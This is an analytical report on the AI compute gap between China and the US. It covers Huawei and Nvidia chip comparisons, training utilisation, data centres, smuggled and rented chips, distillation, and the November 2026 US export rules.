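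Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between using inference compute to serve customers and using it inside a training programme. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's results for o1, which scored higher on a mathematics test both with more post-training and with more time to reason. A developer can combine the two by letting a model reason at length, keeping its best work and training a successor on it. The successor may need fewer tokens to reach the same answers. Ruiloba Portilla thinks falling costs have made this loop practical, but found no direct evidence that companies are running it.

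A company with few chips can save some compute by training on a stronger model's answers, since somebody else has already generated and selected them. If the leader prevents this, the company needs more chips of its own for training.

### Rationing and higher prices in China

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers within days of announcing the model. It said demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity, according to *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connected the pause to China's wider chip shortage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, but that the main cause was more likely a failure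 to predict K3's popularity.

The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot was already discussing a much larger Kimi K4, and that training it would take more of Nvidia's advanced chips than the company had access to. Using chips to serve K3 makes training K4 harder.

DeepSeek raised its prices instead. In May it had announced a permanent 75% discount on V4, but by the end of June it was planning a surcharge for busy hours, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. The planned peak price for V4 Pro was $1.77 per million output tokens, but the final increase was much larger.

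| V4 Pro | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Early August 2026, all hours | $0.87 |
| From mid-August, off-peak | $1.98 |
| From mid-August, peak | $3.96 |

*The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) is the source for the new prices. The peak price applies during Beijing's office hours, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. with a two-hour break at noon, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), and only on weekdays, according to paddo. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the scheme to an electricity market, where higher prices move some demand to quieter times.

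The general price increase is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to charge more. 沈 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro来了，但IPO前还有两场硬仗*, described DeepSeek as preparing for a possible stock-market listing and needing to show that it could turn popularity into profit. The doubling of prices during office hours is better evidence, since a company with plenty of idle chips would have less reason to push customers to use its service in the evening.

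Companies outside China are also running short of compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that worldwide demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Some of the rationing might therefore have happened without export controls, although the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to relieve the shortage by buying more compute.

### Is the number of AI workers the real advantage?

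In a 2025 RAND commentary, Lennart Heim argued that comparing each country's best model misses the main American advantage. He expected China to match American models that year, but thought the US, with about ten times the compute, could put ten times as many AI workers into research, logistics and other jobs. The extra output would bring more investment and innovation, so the advantage would compound. The compute shares in the essay's chart, 77% for the US and 12% for China, give a smaller ratio of about six.

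Heim's argument explains how China can have a nearly equal model and still get much less from it. The argument holds only if there is enough useful work for all the agents that more chips can run, and if companies can use the results. A factory that needs a hundred AI engineers won't become ten times as productive with a thousand.

Models that need less compute could reduce the American advantage by letting China run more workers on each chip. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. However, Gordon notes that Chinese companies accept lower profit margins to win customers, so these prices are a poor measure of the compute used. Low token prices also don't guarantee a low cost per task. 沈 cites CAISI's finding that V4 Pro cost between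 53% less and 41% more per completed task than the model it was compared with, depending on the test.

More efficient models let China run more agents, but the US benefits too, as it does from better training methods. DeepSeek's lighter V4 Flash scored 154.4 on Epoch AI's index at the end of July, five points more than V4 Pro had scored in April. Google's lighter model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had scored 154.1 ten days earlier. If both countries can run equally good models with the same compute per agent, the number of agents each can run is still proportional to its chips.

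Open weights are a stronger challenge to Heim's argument, because they let a Chinese developer reach customers without serving them on its own chips. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that releasing K3's weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Gordon reports that in one week of July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The figure covers only one week on a site popular with developers, but larger companies use these models too. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM.

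Heim also expected the compute shortage to limit China's influence abroad, because China would struggle to provide AI services to other countries. The popularity of China's open models is evidence against this prediction. Others can run them wherever they have the chips, and Moonshot itself can still sell access to K3.

A free model such as K3 helps American companies at least as much as it helps Chinese companies with fewer chips, because American companies can download the same weights. When an American company runs K3 on American chips, the agents do that company's work, and the US gets most of the output. A Chinese laboratory that wants a thousand more agents for its own research still has to find chips to run them. K3 also needs a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

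## Can many older chips do the work of fewer new ones?

A country that can't get enough of the newest chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones. This works fairly well for running trained models. It also works for training, but replacing each new chip usually takes more old ones than the specifications suggest. But China has no surplus of weaker chips, since its leading chip designer, Huawei, makes only about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia.

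### Chips, power and money for one training run

According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about a seventh as many operations per second as Nvidia's B300 at 4 bits and about a fifth as many at 8 bits. It performs half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap is smaller for Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, which is a third as fast as Nvidia's B200 at 16 bits, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

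| Chip | Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | Power, in watts | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 700 | $26,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 | not given | $20,000 |
| H100 | 1 | 3.3 | 700 | $44,000 at release |
| B200 | about 2.5 | 8 | 1,000 | $35,000 |
| B300 | about 2.5 | 8 | 1,200 | $40,000 |

The prices of the 910C and B200 follow from Blablová and Rahman's estimates of performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes the price of the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. The 950 scores lower than the 910C because Huawei made the 950's processors smaller, probably so that fewer would have defects.

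Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, and both sides' chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| | 100,000 B200s | 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2.26 × 10²⁰ |
| Length of the run | 64 days | 64 days |
| Power for the chips alone | 100 megawatts | 210 megawatts |
| Price of the chips alone | $3.5 billion | $7.8 billion |

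On these figures, the older chips finish in the same time but need a little over twice as much power and money. Servers, networks and buildings add much more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site with about 113,000 chips, nearly all of them 910Cs, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. At that rate, 300,000 chips would use about 450 megawatts and cost $17 billion. A government or a very large company could afford that, so if three old chips really did the work of one new one, money alone would not stop China from training a model of this size.

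### Why the exchange rate gets worse in training

The calculation assumed that both clusters reach 40% of their peak. Engineers call this share utilisation, and they usually calculate it as

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

The top line is the arithmetic the model needs, and the bottom line is what the chips could do if they never paused. (Some versions, such as the one in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), add a term for relating tokens to one another.) If the 910Cs reached only 30% utilization, the run would take 86 days instead of 64, or the developer would need 400,000 chips to finish on time. At 19%, the run would take more than four months, or the developer would need about 630,000 chips.

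Utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows because the chips have to share one job. Training takes more memory than running a model because it stores several extra numbers for every parameter. When Huawei trained its Pangu Pro model, it split each matrix multiplication across eight chips and divided the model's layers among five groups of chips, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). One copy of the model therefore needed at least 40 chips. A big cluster trains many such copies on different data and combines their corrections at every step to keep them identical.

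Eight chips that share a multiplication must exchange their partial results before they can start the next one. If a developer replaces them with 24 chips that are a third as fast, each chip does a third of the arithmetic but still sends and receives about as much data as before. Suppose a training step on the fast chips takes eight seconds of arithmetic and two seconds of communication, so arithmetic fills 80% of the time. The slow chips also need eight seconds for arithmetic, but if their links are half as fast, communication takes four seconds and arithmetic fills only 67% of the time. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by running communication and arithmetic at the same time, as DeepSeek did with its H800s.

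The whole cluster also has to wait for its slowest chip. If each chip has a one-in-100,000 chance of stalling during a step, at least one chip will stall in 63% of steps on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and in 95% of steps on a cluster of 300,000.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If a chip fails once in five years on average, 100,000 chips produce a failure every 26 minutes and 300,000 produce one every nine minutes. Operators regularly save the model's state and restart from the last copy after a failure. If each failure wastes three minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 11% of its time and the larger one about 34%. Operators of very large clusters therefore need ways to isolate a fault without stopping the rest of the cluster.

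Software affects every one of these losses because it controls which chip does what and when. Nvidia has refined its CUDA software since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they still couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The choice of software can also greatly change the speed of identical Nvidia hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, a rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

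### Measured results on both kinds of chip

Huawei has shown that good engineering can recover much of the loss. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0% on about 6,000 after Huawei's engineers adapted the model and software to the hardware. Training ran 2.4 times as fast on one and a half times as many chips. For the smaller Pangu Pro, similar changes raised utilisation by 35% relative to its starting level. These are Huawei's own figures for its own models, and 6,000 chips is a small cluster by the standards of the leading American companies.

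Nvidia's chips don't always run at a higher share of their peak speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady operation for a language model trained on B300s, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. A faster chip is harder to keep busy, but it can still do more work at a lower percentage. At 21%, a B300 performs about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while a 910C at 30% would perform about 230 trillion. At those rates, about two of the older 910Cs would do the work of one B300, which is fewer than the chips' specifications suggest.

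Cunningham (2026) reaches a much less favourable ratio in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Cunningham models whole systems and estimates that a GB300 (a B300 paired with an Nvidia processor) has eight to ten times the training output of a 910C or a 950DT. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which Cunningham estimates at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, training would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the 950DTs, or 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of GB300s could "theoretically" finish in five days.

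The five-day figure probably overstates the speed of Nvidia's chips, because it implies that they sustain nearly half of their 16-bit peak throughout the run. If they managed only Beam's average of 18%, they would take about 14 days, and one GB300 would do the work of between three and four Ascends. A developer with better software than Beam's, or one that trains in 8-bit numbers, would get more out of each GB300. So one GB300 could plausibly replace about three to ten Ascends in training the largest models, but no public test has run the same large model on both kinds of cluster.

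### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoDs

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting far more of them with fast links. Nvidia's standard system, the NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one rack, where they can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so Nvidia designs its software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack.

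The CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, joins 384 of the 910Cs across 16 racks. Copper cables connect the chips within each rack and optical fibres connect the racks. Each chip gets 400 gigabytes per second, less than half of Nvidia's figure, but it keeps that speed across the whole group. The specifications of the chips give these totals for a CloudMatrix and an NVL72 with B200s:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
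|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 |
| Total memory, in terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power for the chips alone, in kilowatts | 269 | 72 | 3.7 |

The Huawei system therefore beats the Nvidia rack in total, at the cost of using more than twice as much power for each operation.

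Huawei plans much larger clusters. In September 2025, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented "SuperPoDs" that connect thousands of chips, and he described such a cluster as one logical machine (Fortune, 2025). The first, due at the end of 2026, has 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Its performance in 8-bit arithmetic equals that of about 4,100 H100s, or 23 Nvidia racks of B300s. A version with 15,488 chips is due a year later. Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad as demand in China exceeds supply, so most of these systems should stay in China.

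Eight thousand chips can't all exchange data at full speed, so Huawei arranges them in tiers. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Huawei advertises a link speed equal to about one terabyte per second in each direction, slightly more than a Blackwell chip has in Nvidia's rack. But this is only the speed at which each chip can send data into the shared network. Data bound for a distant pod passes through several switches, where it competes with other traffic for bandwidth. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which an outsider would need to know to judge the system.

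The design suits some models better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each holds only a few. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes running DeepSeek's models this way. The chips then exchange many small messages, so how quickly a link can start sending matters more than how much it can carry. If the software fails to keep most of the other traffic local, the upper tiers of the network become congested and the extra chips add little.

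### Why older chips are better at running models

The arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's chips has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth, so an older chip trails less in bandwidth than in arithmetic. At the doubling times Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip four years behind has about a seventh of the newest chip's arithmetic throughput but more than 40% of its bandwidth. The 950DT fits this pattern closely, with a seventh of the B300's 4-bit throughput and half its bandwidth.

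Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write an answer. The 140-gigabyte model described earlier just fits in the memory of a 950DT, which takes 35 milliseconds to read the model's parameters for each token, while a B300 takes 17.5 milliseconds. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

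Huawei has divided the 950 into two products along these lines. A model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950PR handles this step with cheaper memory that moves 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT generates the answers and has the scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Cunningham estimates that a GB300 generates 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as a 950DT, and that the two use about the same energy per token, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much. These estimates come from a hardware model, and Cunningham expects real fleets to process only about 45% to 70% of what it predicts. According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham thinks this four-to-one ratio is reasonable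 for running models but far too favourable to Huawei for training them.

DeepSeek appears to be planning on the same basis. According to TechNode (2026), it intends to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users, with no current plans to train on them. Together, 160,000 of these chips would match about 32,000 B300s in 8-bit arithmetic but 80,000 in memory bandwidth. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Using these chips to answer users would free DeepSeek's Nvidia hardware for training, so chips that are poor at training can still help a developer train models.

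### What Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies used little domestic hardware for training until recently. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western chips. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024. Huawei followed with the Pangu models and says Pangu Ultra performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

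The evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips is less clear than some headlines suggested. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Ascends, and Reuters reported that the company had used them for some of the training. But "training" can mean the main run or later stages such as reinforcement learning, which is closer to running a model, and Huawei didn't specify which stage had used its chips. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later training, but finds no evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's main run.

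Meituan, a food-delivery company, makes a stronger claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Training used about 48 billion parameters per token and 35 trillion tokens, so it took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said each had less memory than an H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

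Cunningham tested whether the numbers fit together. At 30% utilisation, and allowing for failures and restarts, the run would need about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, which agrees with Meituan's technical report. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved state because training had gone wrong. Outsiders can't check this, and Meituan hasn't published its utilisation or the time it lost to breakdowns, but nothing in the account is implausible.

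LongCat took about as much compute as V4 Pro's main run, so domestic chips can evidently train a model of that size. LongCat ranks near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. At LongCat's estimated speed, the same 50,000 chips would need four and a half years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on the scale of the larger American ones.

Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for most of a year, could support the experiments and final run of a largely domestic project on the scale of Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs, as one would expect if they had a choice and found Ascends slower or riskier.

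### Horinger and cheap electricity

Chinese companies are building large sites for domestic chips, and Huawei's campus at Horinger is the one outsiders know most about. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures to count the cooling units on its roofs and work out how much power the buildings could handle. They identified the running buildings by their blurred fan blades, then estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. Their estimate of the campus's computing power is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

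That makes Horinger about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, when the record on Epoch AI's list was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Its hardware is therefore two years behind, but a model trained there in 2026 could be much better than one from 2024 because algorithms have improved. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, 1.7 times its present size. The world record will grow almost sixfold in that time if it keeps doubling every seven months.

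Other Chinese sites may grow faster. Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that contains only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Its power capacity doesn't show how many chips are inside, though, and the report describes several clusters of about 10,000 chips, each a fifth of the number Meituan says it used.

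China's electricity supply makes it easier for the country to use inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains. It argues that Huawei could therefore use more chips and optical links despite the extra power they need. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that the electricity boom could help China narrow the gap in AI. The government also encourages companies to build data centres in western regions, where power is cheaper.

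China's ready supply of electricity matters more than its low price. If the 300,000 Ascends from the earlier example draw 450 megawatts for 86 days and electricity costs six cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $56 million. The $17 billion site costs about $1 billion over the same 86 days if it lasts four years, so even free electricity would save only about 5%. But a Chinese company can probably get a 450-megawatt connection sooner than an American one. This would narrow the gap if American companies had chips they couldn't plug in, but it doesn't help a Chinese company that can't find 300,000 chips.

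### Training across several sites

If no single site is large enough, a developer could try to train one model across several. In December 2025, China opened an experimental network that links computing centres in 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, repeats the claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre.

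Whether chips in different cities can train one model together depends on how the developer divides the work. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre. Chips that share each multiplication exchange data hundreds of times or more in every training step, so putting them in different cities would add seconds of waiting to each step. Training a complete copy of the model in each city works better, because the cities only have to combine their corrections. For a model as large as LongCat, at two bytes per parameter, that means sending 3.2 terabytes, which would take about 2.6 seconds over a connection of 10 terabits per second. That delay is tolerable if a step lasts half a minute. The cities can also combine their corrections less often, but the copies then become less alike and may learn less from the same data.

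A figure of 98% is therefore believable for some jobs, but it doesn't show that several modest sites could train a frontier model as well as one large site. The sites would also need compatible chips. Cunningham points out that China's chipmakers use different software, number formats and communication systems, so a developer can't simply add another firm's chips to a cluster of Ascends. The other firms' chips are still useful for running experiments, generating practice answers and serving customers, because separate machines can do that work without waiting for each other.

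## How much restricted computing power and capability gets through anyway?

About half of the compute that Chinese AI companies use probably comes from American chips smuggled into China or rented abroad. Distillation also gives Chinese companies part of what American developers learned using their own chips. The lags that analysts measured up to mid-2026 therefore result from controls with large leaks. In November 2026, the US government and American companies moved against all three leaks.

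### Where China's compute comes from

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, tries to count every chip that Chinese companies could use around the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
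| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is fairly firm because the sellers are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations with many uncertain inputs. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that China's models should need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, but they claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

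A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

Ownership figures leave out most of the restricted computing power and capability that gets through. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14% of the world's stock. Removing those chips would cut that total by slightly more than half and add about three months to the lag, under the formula used earlier (with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold).

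### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow of smuggled chips from both ends. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted in 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of them come from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Another 111,000 H100-equivalents are missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment for only about 86,000.

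Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators must also miss a lot of smuggling. If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 560,000. If they detect only 10%, the total rises to 1.4 million, and if they detect 80%, it falls below 180,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI's central guess of 25% relies on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

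On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that journalists found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. This gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The combined estimate is 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of the compute inside China.

Both figures build on an estimate of smuggling in 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so ChinaTalk's lower figure is not independent support. A single news story can also change these figures a lot. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

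Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a larger total than any of these studies, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If a server draws twice the power of its GPUs, that is enough for 1.1 million H100s, or for B200s with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. But the article appeared in December 2026 and may include nearly a year more of smuggling than the other studies.

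A ban on a legal chip evidently removes less compute than the lost sales suggest, because smuggling increases in response. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what legal H20 sales had been adding each quarter. However, smugglers brought in far fewer chips than those sales had, so they replaced much less of the memory that makes the H20 good at running models, and some of the smuggled chips would have arrived without the restriction.

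The controls still set Chinese companies back when chips are smuggled in. A smuggled chip can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a company with a fixed budget can buy only half to two-thirds as many. By the formula, that adds about two to three months to its lag. Nvidia also won't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well they work in large clusters.

### Chips rented abroad

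Until November 2026, export controls did not cover renting computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this conclusion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. In May 2026, the bureau reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located (BIS, 2026). Such a company could still rent the same chips from a foreign owner.

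Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese developers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. Its estimate of a million H100-equivalents depends heavily on one cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. King puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million. The top figure is an upper bound on what could be available to rent, not a likely value.

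Distance from the data centre probably hardly matters for training, as a reader argued after ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips so far away. Only the chips have to be close together, and the engineers who start the run can be on another continent. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

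Rented compute was also on course to grow faster than compute from other sources. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports estimates the Institute for Progress made in October 2026, before the new rule. Chinese AI companies rented about 24% of their compute from data centres abroad and got about 22% from smuggled chips. The institute expected their total compute to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, with rented chips supplying 43% of the increase.

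### What distillation transfers

To distil a model, a developer sends it questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. The stronger model has already done the part that takes the most computing power, finding an answer that works. Suppose the developer's model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts and the stronger model solves it half the time. Collecting one good answer then takes an average of 200 attempts with the developer's model, but only two with the stronger one. If the developer's model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, but the stronger model's answers still give it successful examples to learn from.

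The amounts of text collected for distillation are small by the standards of AI training. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 46 billion tokens, or 0.14% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost $2.3 million.

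Distillation can't replace the main training run, because a developer needs a capable model of its own before a stronger model's answers are much use, and it needs chips to train that model. The answers also don't include the stronger model's parameters, its training data or the experiments that led to it. They help most with the kinds of question the developer thought to ask.

American companies also hold back some of the most useful material. They often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the full reasoning. Their models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer good answers to copy in the field where Chinese models trail most. Outsiders also can't distil a model before its developer releases it.

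Distillation tends to turn delay into latency. A developer can start copying a model only once it is available, and then needs a few months to collect its answers, train on them and test the result. If copying were all that mattered, the lag would stay at a few months however large the leader's compute advantage grew. But the follower's own model must also keep growing, so a widening compute gap eventually limits how much it can learn from the leader's.

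### The accusations and the evidence

In April 2026, the White House's science office accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. CNAS (2026), which quotes the memorandum, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil. Its main concern is AI that speeds up AI research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic has accused of distillation, already says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

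The accused companies have only partly responded. DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though its web training text included pages written by AI. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in November.

None of this measures how much distillation helps. Anthropic's count shows how often somebody queried Claude, but not how many answers Moonshot trained on or how much those answers improved its models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the Chinese companies could do. Epoch AI's view that distillation narrows the gap several-fold is an informed judgement. Better evidence would come from watching what happens when the supply of answers shrinks.

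### November 2026

Nvidia tightened its terms for overseas cloud rentals before the government acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had climbed to $2.8 million. Three days later, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, described Chinese companies hurrying to rent capacity before Washington could restrict it.

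The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to linked data centres combined and also covers chips whose owner later changes their use. The limit is low, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak would take two and a half years to perform the 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations that Cunningham estimates for a model the size of Kimi K3.

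Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, even if no Chinese customer is involved, but qualifying American companies are exempt. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026).

The rule doesn't stop all renting immediately. Data centres that already provided large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products in online shops and posts on social media, though 정 notes that conditions apply. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance may therefore keep some of their foreign compute, but not for training frontier models.

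On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them any item covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing may affect chip rental as well as smuggling. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the seven companies, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

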